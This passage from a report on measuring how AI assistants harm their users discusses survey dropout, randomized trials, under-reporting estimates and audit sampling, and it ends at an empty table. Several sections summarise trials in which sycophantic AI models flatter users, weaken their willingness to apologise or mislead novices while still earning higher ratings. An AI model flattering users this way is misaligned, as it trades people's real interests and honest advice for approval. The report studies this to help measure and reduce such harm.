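The people who are doing worst may be the first to stop answering. Suppose 1,000 users join and 700 are still replying after six months, of whom 35, or 5 percent, have declined. If 15 percent of the 300 who left had also declined, the true figure would be 80 out of 1,000, or 8 percent. If nothing is known about the 300, it could be anywhere from 3.5 to 33.5 percent. The team should ask people for a second contact method when they join, use it after two missed checks, and offer a one-question exit form to anyone who wants to leave. It should also publish how the leavers were doing when they last answered.

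Monitoring may also change the people it follows. A monthly question about friends could remind Anna to phone one. To test for this, the team could give a random part of the sample only the first and last checks.

It is also unclear whether users should give an AI company a monthly record of their sleep, savings and friendships. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* cites a national survey in which 12.3 percent of patients had at some point withheld information from a clinician because they worried about the privacy or security of their records. Users may trust a technology company less than a doctor. Keeping the answers with the outside team would help, as would a binding promise not to use them for advertising, model training or decisions about accounts. The therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts were afraid of what would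 happen if they disclosed them, so the team should tell volunteers before they start which answers could lead it to contact anyone else.

Like a survey, monitoring picks up people who would have got worse anyway. There may be many of them, because people often ask an assistant for advice when something is already going wrong. Bystedt and colleagues point out that a patient who declines during therapy might have declined further without it, and the same could be true of someone who uses an assistant.

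Comparing each user with similar users helps identify those in unusual trouble, but it can hide a harm that affects everyone. If regular use makes each person lose an hour of sleep a week, the expected course will already include that loss, and nobody will trigger an alert. To detect the harm, the developer would need to compare these users with people randomly assigned to have no assistant or a different version of it.

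## Comparing groups of users by random assignment

Suppose a developer has two versions of its assistant. When someone asks for help with a difficult message, the current version drafts one immediately, while the new version first asks what the person wants from the relationship. The developer randomly assigns each user a version and, three months later, asks all of them whether anyone close to them has stopped speaking to them. If 2.5 percent of users with the current version say yes, compared with 2.0 percent with the new one, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the current version is causing some users to lose close relationships.

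This comparison works even if nobody knows why a friendship ended. Anna would answer yes while blaming herself, and her answer would count as much as that of someone who blamed the assistant. Random assignment spreads careless users, fragile friendships and self-critical people about evenly across the groups, so none of these can explain the gap. It can also reveal a harm that affects every regular user, such as the lost hour of sleep. Users only need to be able to report how long they slept, even if they don't consider the lost sleep a harm.

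The comparison can't identify which individuals were harmed, though. Out of 10,000 people with the current version, 250 would lose someone, and about 200 of them would have lost someone anyway. The trial can't show whether Anna is among the other 50. The developer can use the result to change the product, but still won't know which users to apologise to.

Users' beliefs can still distort the result if one version of the assistant changes how people answer questions. A flattering assistant might persuade someone that losing a friend didn't matter, so here too the developer should ask about events rather than "bad experiences".

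### What to vary and what to measure

A developer can vary the whole model, one trait such as agreeableness, a safeguard, or access to the assistant. Comparing whole models helps the developer decide which one to release, but if the models differ in several ways, the developer has to change one trait at a time to learn which difference mattered. Only taking the assistant away from some users can show whether people would be better off without it, since two versions may be equally bad.

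The main outcome should be something that matters after the conversation, such as the loss of a friendship, money or sleep. Collecting ordinary ratings from the same people is also useful, because if users prefer the version that leaves them worse off, the developer has direct evidence that its feedback data can't be trusted on that point.

The developer should name the main outcome before the experiment starts, because if it checks 20 outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, at least one will probably differ between the groups by chance. It should also count everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, even people who stop using the assistant. Otherwise, people who quit because a version upset them would be missing from that version's results.

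### Trials of flattering advice

The *Science* study that found flattery in 11 leading AI systems, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also included experiments on 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with an AI that the researchers had told to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable AI felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher, according to a preprint about the same experiment (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

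But the researchers measured intentions right after the chat, not whether anyone apologised, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other AI was also instructed to disapprove, so the gap between the two is probably larger than that between flattery and a neutral answer.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Here too, users gave higher ratings to the AI with the worse outcome. The difference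 in satisfaction was small, though, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, participants who talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral AI. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic.

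Users don't always rate a more flattering AI higher. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, a more sycophantic one or none. The ordinary AI offered 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, and it improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. The more sycophantic AI did less to bring people closer together, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

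In that trial, users gave lower ratings to the version that did less to correct their leanings. The result may not extend to advice about a quarrel, because few people take their view of a stock forecast as personally as their view of a friend. But it suggests that users can notice and dislike excessive flattery.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran two experiments with 398 people, who either debated policy with an AI or got its feedback on emails they had written. Participants found an AI instructed to prioritise accuracy less respectful and less satisfying than the same model without special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the AI instructed to prioritise accuracy was right 82 percent of the time and the ordinary one 60 percent. Participants' final emails were of similar quality whichever AI they used, but with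 only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

Equal ratings can be misleading too. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. The sycophantic one misled them, but they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability, and most couldn't tell the two apart.

### Trials of personal advice and repeated use

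*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The advice group's well-being was slightly lower than the control group's just after the conversation and about the same at follow-up.

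People who had followed the personal advice said it made them feel better, rating it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies also rated them about one point higher, so the higher ratings did not show that the personal advice worked. When the researchers compared whole groups, personal advice was no better than a chat about hobbies on either ratings or well-being. A developer that looked only at satisfied users who had followed the advice would have missed this.

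The institute and the University of Oxford also studied companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to create five versions that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees, from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the colder ones, but there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health.

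Users rated the warmer versions 11 points higher for engagement after the first conversation but 4 points higher after the twentieth, so early ratings exaggerated even the appeal of warmth.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. After a month, those who discussed emotions had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated their conversations 2 points more likeable but 4 points less helpful. A developer who chose the topic users liked more would therefore have picked the one with the worse outcome, whereas using the helpfulness ratings would have avoided this mistake. The difference may reflect a missed benefit more than damage from the emotional conversations, because people who had them did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, though that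 comparison was not randomized.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

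People with a voice version seemed slightly less lonely than people with text once the researchers adjusted for time spent. The adjustment is a problem because the voice versions themselves led people to chat for longer, so voice and text users who chatted for the same time are no longer randomly assigned groups. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is harmful. Users who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, which is a reason not to treat trust as a sign that things are going well.

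In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to block AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. That group also saw more people in person and was still less lonely two weeks after access returned. General well-being did not change detectably.

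A developer would normally take such regular use as a sign of satisfaction. The users' own accounts of giving it up only partly agreed with the measured result. Of the 14-day group's comments, 42 percent described better social interactions, 42 percent described little or no change, and 9 percent described worse or mixed interactions.

Participants in this trial knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for 14 days could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. About 86 percent of the 14-day group finished the trial, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than average, those who remained would look lonelier than the full group was. An analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but it could account only for differences that the researchers had measured.

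### How many users a trial needs

When a bad outcome is rare, a trial needs a great many people. Suppose it happens to 2.0 percent of users with one version and 2.5 percent with the other. Two choices determine the size of the trial. A 5 percent significance level means that if the versions were equally safe, one trial in 20 would wrongly find a difference. A power of 80 percent means that if the rise is real, four trials in five would detect it. The usual formula is:

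users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.000025, or about 13,800 users per group. One group would have about 276 bad outcomes and the other 345. With 1,000 users per group, we would expect 20 and 25, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

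| Rate with the safer version | Rate with the worse version | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | 141,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.025% | 1.4 million |

A large developer has enough accounts for any row of this table, but too few users may answer the follow-up survey. If one in five replies, the developer has to invite 69,000 people per group to hear from 13,800. Searching logs for regret needs no replies, but it could make a version look more harmful just because people come back to it more often and so have more chances to mention a regret.

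Outside researchers would struggle to recruit even the sample in the second row. Paying 27,600 people $10 each would cost $276,000, and the largest trial described above had 2,302 participants divided among nine conditions. A trial that size can detect a doubling of a common harm or a moderate shift in an average. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised relationship advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) calculated that 380 people per group would give at least 90 percent power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a trial provides almost no evidence about a harm that affects one user in 500.

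Outsiders can detect a difference with fewer participants by recruiting people for whom the outcome is common. Among people in the middle of a serious quarrel with a friend, perhaps 20 percent would lose the friend with one version and 25 percent with the other. Detecting that difference takes about 1,100 people per group. The result would apply only to people who are quarrelling, but they are the ones who need advice about quarrels. Several teams could also ask the same outcome questions and pool their data.

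### Short follow-up, paid volunteers and hidden minorities

Most of these trials lasted a month or less, but damage to a career or a marriage could take much longer to appear. Even opinions of the assistant take time to settle. Akbulut and colleagues found that how useful people found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Researchers could contact the same people again after six months, though some will have stopped answering.

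Paid participants also use assistants differently from people who come with a problem of their own. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial received $100 and chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to it to accept.

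Averages can hide a badly harmed minority. If 990 users each gain one point on a well-being scale and ten each lose 50, the average still rises by about half a point. Counting the people who got much worse in each group, as well as comparing averages, can reveal this harm. Luettgau and colleagues did this for depression and anxiety, and found that roughly 6 to 8 percent of people deteriorated whichever conversation they had. This is evidence against a large effect, but the trial was too small to rule out deterioration in an extra one or two percent of people.

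Kirk and colleagues looked for people who liked the AI less as the weeks went by but felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person would show the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, they estimated one more for every 11. The pattern is not an illness, and many people who show it may come to no harm, but it was not visible in the average health scores.

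### When a trial would be unethical

Medical researchers are supposed to randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better. A developer can apply the same rule. It may give a new safeguard to a random half of its users if it doesn't know whether the safeguard works, but it shouldn't withhold one it has good reason to think prevents suicides. It also shouldn't deliberately make an assistant worse to see how many friendships end, when it can get much the same information by testing an improvement against the current version. Only volunteers should have their access taken away, since some people depend on an assistant for their work or because of a disability.

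Researchers who expose people to flattery have taken precautions. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts and told participants afterwards that the AI's verdict on them had been part of the experiment. Without that explanation, some would have left believing that the verdict, favourable or not, was impartial. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their model was heightening the emotion in conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

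Precautions can also make a trial less informative. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply, so leaving it out would have been hard to justify. But the filter meant that the trial tested a safer assistant than the one the public was using.

### When a staggered release can replace a trial

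Sometimes events divide users almost as well as random assignment does. If a developer releases a new version in some countries in March and in others in June, researchers can compare the two sets of users during the months in between. This is a natural experiment, and it exposes nobody to anything they wouldn't have received anyway.

Because countries differ, researchers should compare changes and not just levels. Suppose the share of users who lost a close friend rises from 2.0 to 2.6 percent in the early countries and from 1.8 to 1.9 percent in the late ones. The share in the early countries would probably have risen by 0.1 percentage points anyway, which leaves 0.5 points to attribute to the new version.

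This reasoning holds only if the two sets of countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether both sets changed similarly in earlier months, and whether anything else happened at the time, such as a price cut or a school holiday. The order of release must also be unrelated to users' problems. If paying customers get the version first, or users choose when to switch, the groups may differ in ways that affect their friendships. Using only two countries is risky however many people answer, because a single local event could produce the whole difference.

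Releasing a model too quickly can also ruin the comparison. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update so fast that similar people had different versions for hardly any time. A developer that releases a model to groups of users in random order over several weeks gets a proper trial with little extra effort. If it also publishes which regions received the model on which dates, outside researchers can make the comparison with their own surveys, without access to anyone's account.

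## Estimating how many harms remain unseen

A randomised trial is slow and expensive, while a count of complaints is something most developers already have. It is tempting to work backwards from that count to the number of people harmed. To do this, a developer has to know how often a harm turns into a complaint:

expected reports = users × harm rate × share who notice × share who blame the AI × share who report

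Each share applies only to people who passed the step before, so the fourth term is a share of the people who noticed the harm, and the last is a share of those who blamed the AI. For simplicity, the formula assumes that people who blame themselves never report the harm, though some do contact support. It also leaves out mistaken reports of problems that had nothing to do with the AI.

Suppose two products each have 1,000,000 users. For each product, half of the people harmed notice the harm, and 5 percent of those who blame the AI report it.

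| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 2% | 0.67% |
| People harmed | 20,000 | 6,667 |
| Notice the harm | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| Blame the AI | 3,000 (30%) | 3,000 (90%) |
| Send a report | 150 | 150 |

Product A harms three times as many people as product B, but both developers receive 150 reports. Waiting for more reports won't reveal the difference, because each developer can expect another 150 next year.

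Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict exactly the same data. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a study of the problems residents report to their city, proves that the number of reported incidents isn't enough to determine the reporting rate. Similarly, the number of reported AI harms isn't enough to determine the harm rate.

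Changes in the number of reports are just as ambiguous. If product A starts telling users that good answers depend on good prompts, the share who blame the AI might fall from 30 to 15 percent. The developer would then receive 75 reports instead of 150, even though the product harms as many people as before.

### Finding the missing shares elsewhere

American colleges face this problem with sexual assault. The law requires them to publish the number of assaults reported to them each year, but many victims never report. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) analysed these figures for 1,973 colleges from 2014 to 2019. In 42 percent of the yearly records the number was zero, including at some colleges with as many as 36,000 students. Their model starts from a typical rate of about 4 assaults per 1,000 people a year, which would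 mean well over 100 a year at a college with 36,000 students.

Bradshaw and Blei use a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and updates it using the data. Vague priors don't solve the problem. Bradshaw and Blei cite earlier work showing that some standard vague priors make the expected number of assaults infinite. They instead based their priors on a national crime survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them to the police.

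Their results suggest that victims became more likely to report during those years. The number of reports rose by nearly half between 2014 and 2018, which could otherwise look like a rise in assaults. But the estimates are only as good as the survey, and questions like the ones it asks found far fewer rapes among college women than the explicit questions Fisher and colleagues used. If the survey misses many victims, the model will underestimate the harm too.

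With better outside information, researchers can estimate every step separately. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for food poisoning. American laboratories confirm about 72,000 infections a year with *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea. The researchers used a survey of the public to estimate how many people with diarrhoea see a doctor and give a stool sample. They used other data to estimate how many laboratories test for the bacterium and how often a test misses it.

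Each confirmed infection represented about 53 actual ones, or 3.8 million in total. After removing infections caught abroad or from something other than food, Scallan Walter and colleagues estimated 1.9 million cases a year. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for each step, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.7 and 3.8 million, a more than fivefold range even with good data on every step.

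A developer can estimate the last two shares in the formula with a survey that first asks users what happened, then whom they blame and whom they told. A survey alone won't give the share who notice, so the developer also needs to search conversations or compare groups.

### Correcting biased ratings

Ratings have a similar gap. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, published by Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco in May 2026, presents a method for estimating what share of all replies a person would find satisfactory, including replies that nobody rated.

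Software first sorts conversations by topic. For each topic, the developer sees only the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It doesn't know what share of replies were satisfactory, or how often satisfied and dissatisfied users each leave ratings. Suppose 1,000 conversations about one topic produce 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 400 users were satisfied and 10 percent of both satisfied and dissatisfied users left a rating. They would also result if 800 users were satisfied and 5 percent of them left a rating, compared with 30 percent of the 200 who were dissatisfied.

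Morandi and Viswanathan choose between such explanations by drawing on outside knowledge of how people use the thumbs buttons. In their preferred model, they start by assuming that about 7 percent of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to do so, but they let both figures vary by topic. They make no strong assumption about the quality of the replies.

The method was tested on a public collection of AI replies that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as satisfactory, so the true share of satisfactory replies was 62.5 percent. The scores were then hidden, and simulated users rated some of the replies. Within a topic, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating.

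| Method | Estimated share satisfactory | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 26% | none given |
| Reweighting by topic, assuming that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate | 36% | 33–40% |
| One response rate for all satisfied users and one for all dissatisfied users | 85% | 83–86% |
| Separate response rates for each topic, with weak assumptions | 30% | 14–53% |
| Separate response rates for each topic, with outside knowledge | 55% | 38–72% |

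Only the last method's range included the truth. The weak assumptions fail because they allow too many explanations, as in the example with 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't rule any out. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but if they are wrong, the result is precise but wrong too. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the test 50 times, the range based on outside knowledge included the truth every time, and the range from reweighting by topic never did.

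A developer can't find the right method by checking which one predicts the ratings best. Reweighting by topic predicted them almost as well as the preferred model did, even though its estimate was 26 points too low.

The test gave the preferred model an advantage, because the simulated satisfied users responded at an average rate of 7 percent, exactly as the model assumed. When the assumptions were wrong, the model could do worse than the raw ratings. In a version where satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the raw ratings were off by only 2.5 points and the preferred model by 12.5. Morandi and Viswanathan advise developers to vary the assumed response rates, and to conclude that the data are too weak if the estimate changes greatly. They also suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have judged by hand.

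In the main test, the raw ratings made the system look far worse than it was, so a developer may be right that its users are happier than their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggest. But the method estimates satisfaction, so it would miss harm to someone like Anna, who was satisfied. If 900 of 1,000 people are satisfied with advice about a quarrel, and 50 of those 900 later lose a friend over it, a perfectly corrected score would be 90 percent, with all 50 counted as successes.

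The correction could even make the estimate less accurate for personal advice. It assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, but people who feel foolish may be less likely to. The correction would then raise the estimate of satisfaction when it should lower it.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish, of which 10 have marks. The first catch presumably included about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so there should be about 500. The same calculation works with lists of people:

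total = number on first list × number on second list ÷ number on both

The developer of product A has reports from 150 people. Suppose a consumer group has a list of 600 people who say the product harmed them, and 30 people are on both lists. The estimated total number of people harmed is 150 × 600 ÷ 30, or 3,000.

The estimate equals the number of people who blame the AI, which is 3,000. Another 7,000 people noticed a harm but blame themselves, so they could not appear on either list. The estimate also leaves out the 10,000 who noticed nothing. A third list of complaints would leave out both groups too.

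The estimate of 3,000 is right only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. People who complain to a company may be more likely than others to complain elsewhere. If that put 60 people on both lists, the estimate would fall to 1,500, and the developer would underestimate even the number of people who blame the AI.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that nobody can check this kind of assumption using the lists alone. Two models that differ only in what they assume about people on neither list can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals. Researchers who can't justify any assumption should not produce an estimate, which is also good advice for a developer whose only lists are complaints.

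The method is more useful when one of the lists doesn't depend on complaints. Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, counted kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital. They found 445 in patients' records. The national reporting system had 36 from the same hospital and period, and 27 were on both lists. The estimated total was 445 × 36 ÷ 27, or about 593, about 6 percent of which had been reported to the national system.

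The true total may be higher than the estimate. About 53 percent of the reported injuries were in the most severe category, compared with 18 percent of those found only in the records. If severe injuries are also easier to spot in a patient's records, the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

An estimate based on two lists of harmed people can count self-blamers even if one list leaves them out, as long as the other includes harmed people at the same rate whomever they blame. Suppose 150 users of product A complained about a harm, and a researcher who checks a random tenth of all users finds 1,000 who noticed one. About 15 of the 150 who complained should be among those 1,000. The estimate is 1,000 × 150 ÷ 15, or 10,000 people who noticed a harm, including those who blame themselves.

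### Checking a random sample

To build an audit sample, researchers pick users or conversations at random, regardless of complaints, and check each one for harm. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine such a sample with an existing list of known cases. In its example, hospital reports had identified 64 of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta as having a recurrence, and researchers then read the medical records of 200 patients picked at random.

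Twelve of the 200 were among the 64 already known. The cancer had returned in 19 of the other 188, or about 10 percent. Applying that share to all 965 patients who weren't on the hospitals' list gives about 97.5 unreported cases. Adding the 64 known cases brings the estimate to 161.5, with a range of 130 to 204. The hospitals' list contained only about 40 percent of that total.

The random sample alone could have produced an estimate, but with a wider range, from 113 to 206. Reports are therefore still useful, because confirmed cases can be counted instead of estimated.

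Social media companies already use audit samples. Facebook's moderation relied mainly on user reports in 2016, according to Facebook (2021), but the company later began publishing estimates of how much of the content people view is hate speech. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar measure for YouTube, where reviewers check the videos in a sample of views to estimate what share of views go to videos that break the rules.

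Such estimates can differ greatly from what users report. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples a platform's content every day. Across the platform's policies, the estimated amount of rule-breaking content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

That system also uses machine learning to decide what to sample, which helps when violations are rare. A developer could check one in ten of the conversations that a classifier considers risky and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each harm found in the first group would then count as 10, and each harm found in the second would count as 1,000. This works only if every conversation has some chance of being selected, including those the classifier considers harmless. A few harms found in the second group can also change the estimate a great deal.

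For personal advice, auditors have to question users as well as read their conversations. Suppose researchers check 5,000 randomly chosen users of each product and find every harm. They should find about 100 harmed users of product A and 33 of product B. By chance, the first figure might fall anywhere from 81 to 119 and the second from 22 to 45, but the researchers could still tell the products apart, which they could not do from 150 reports.

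### Giving a range instead of a single figure

A developer that has only complaints can still estimate how many harms they leave out. For product A, it would estimate the total by dividing the 150 complaints by the share of harmed users who notice the harm, the share who blame the AI and the share who report it. The table shows how the estimate changes when each share varies within an invented but plausible range while the others stay the same.

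| Share | Value in the example | Plausible range | Estimated number of people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 50% | 30–70% | 14,000–33,000 |
| Blame the AI | 30% | 10–90% | 7,000–60,000 |
| Report it | 5% | 2–10% | 10,000–50,000 |

The share of users who blame the AI affects this estimate most, so the developer should measure it first. If all three shares vary at once, the estimate ranges from about 2,400 to 250,000. Publishing only the middle figure of 20,000 would hide how much of the estimate is guesswork.

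An audit sample narrows the range considerably, though some people won't answer. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 users take part, and the researchers find that the product harmed 60 of them. The rate among all 5,000 could be from 1.2 percent, if the product harmed none of the other 2,000, to 41.2 percent, if it harmed all of them. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of users whose answers are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the gap always equals this share when researchers assume nothing about the missing answers.

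Few people would believe either extreme of the range, but researchers have to justify any narrower range. Early in the Covid pandemic, so few people had taken a test that the infection rate was extremely uncertain. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) found that even with some added assumptions, the range of possible rates was about 50 percentage points wide.

For product A, the researchers could phone some of the people who didn't answer. Suppose this convinces them that harm is between half and three times as common among people who didn't answer as among those who did, or 1 to 6 percent. The rate for all 5,000 is then 1.6 to 3.6 percent, which means the product harmed 16,000 to 36,000 of its 1,000,000 users.

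The researchers should also vary their other assumptions. A strict reviewer might decide that the assistant contributed to only 50 of the 60 harms, while a lenient one might count 70. That changes the estimate based on those who answered from 20,000 to between 17,000 and 23,000, a much smaller change than the missing answers could make. The published result could then read, "We estimate that the product harmed 16,000 to 36,000 people, depending mostly on how those who didn't answer compare with those who did." The researchers should add the margin for chance, which widens the range further.

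### When a developer cites few complaints as evidence of safety

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports it receives about drugs, but its slides warn that "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports". Publicity and the time a product has been on the market can affect how many reports arrive, according to the slides. FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* explains that people shouldn't use the reports to compare the safety of two drugs. The agency also searches insurance claims and health records covering more than 300 million people.

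AI developers can make the same mistakes that the FDA warns about. The claims below are invented.

| Claim | Problem | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Our product harmed only 0.015 percent of users" | This is 150 reports divided by 1,000,000 users, which is a reporting rate | The harm rate in an audit sample |
| "Complaints fell by half after the update" | Users may have become less likely to blame the AI or to report | A trial of the two versions, or the same audit before and after |
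| "We have fewer complaints than our competitor" | The products may differ in their users, forms and publicity | The same survey of both products' users |
| "Two independent sources agree that harm is rare" | Both sources may contain only people who blame the AI | A source that includes people who blame themselves |
| "After correction for bias, users were satisfied with 90 percent of replies" | Satisfied users can still come to harm, and the correction depends on assumed response rates | Later outcomes, and the results under other assumptions |

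A reader who is unsure about a claim can ask what the developer would have seen if the product had harmed three times as many people. A developer that counts complaints might still have seen the same 150 reports, as with products A and B. If the developer can't explain why the count would have been higher, it is not evidence of safety.

A report of zero harms is more informative when someone has looked for harm. A developer that receives no complaints about lost friendships has learned almost nothing about how many friendships its users have lost. But if researchers thoroughly check 5,000 randomly chosen users and find no harm, the true rate is probably below 0.06 percent, because a higher rate would usually have produced at least one case. Among 1,000,000 users, up to 600 could still have been harmed at that rate.

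## Making reports easier and setting outside checks

A shorter form, a more visible link and a reply to every report would mostly bring more reports from users who already blame the assistant. In the earlier example, Product A harmed 20,000 people, of whom 3,000 blame the AI and 150 report it. Tripling the reporting rate would produce 450 reports. Even if all 3,000 reported, the developer would not hear from 85 percent of the people harmed.

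Another 7,000 people noticed a harm but blame themselves, so a shorter complaint form wouldn't give them a reason to write. Suppose the developer asked for accounts of bad outcomes instead of complaints, and 5 percent of the 7,000 responded. That would add 350 reports, more than the 300 it would gain by tripling the response from people who blame the AI. A better channel could reach people like Anna if they didn't have to accuse anyone to use it. It won't reach the 10,000 who noticed nothing unless someone close to them reports on their behalf.

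### What raised reporting in hospitals

The best evidence on increasing voluntary reports is again about medicines. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Giving staff a teaching session, a reminder card and a report form worked best. One study instead added questions about drug reactions to the form staff complete when a patient leaves hospital.

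| What hospitals tried | Type of report | Reports compared with usual practice | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, reminder card and form | All | 3.0 times as many | 1.5–5.9 |
| | Serious reactions | 3.3 times | 1.5–7.2 |
| | Drug was the likely cause | 2.5 times | 1.1–5.6 |
| | Unexpected reactions | 4.7 times | 1.8–12.8 |
| | Reactions to new drugs | 8.7 times | 3.4–22.1 |
| Questions on the discharge form | All | 2.1 times | 1.1–3.8 |

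Shalviri and colleagues rate the certainty of all these results as low. The evidence was too weak for them to tell whether other methods worked at all, including emails, financial incentives, a rebuilt online reporting system, and a link to the report form in patients' electronic records. An AI developer would probably try a link first.

The teaching may have helped staff recognise reactions as well as report them, since reports of unexpected reactions rose more than reports overall. But the ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The discharge form instead put the question in front of staff for every patient, whether or not anyone suspected a drug. This was a small step from spontaneous reporting towards active surveillance.

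Even if hospitals tripled the share of reactions they report from 6 percent, the median in the research on under-reporting, to 18 percent, 82 percent would still go unreported. The review also covers only health professionals, and no study in it tried to get patients to report, let alone patients who blamed themselves.

### A report form for people who don't want to complain

The table lists design choices that might bring in reports from these users, with draft wording. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on users of an AI assistant, so the last column gives the closest evidence.

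| Choice | Possible wording | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
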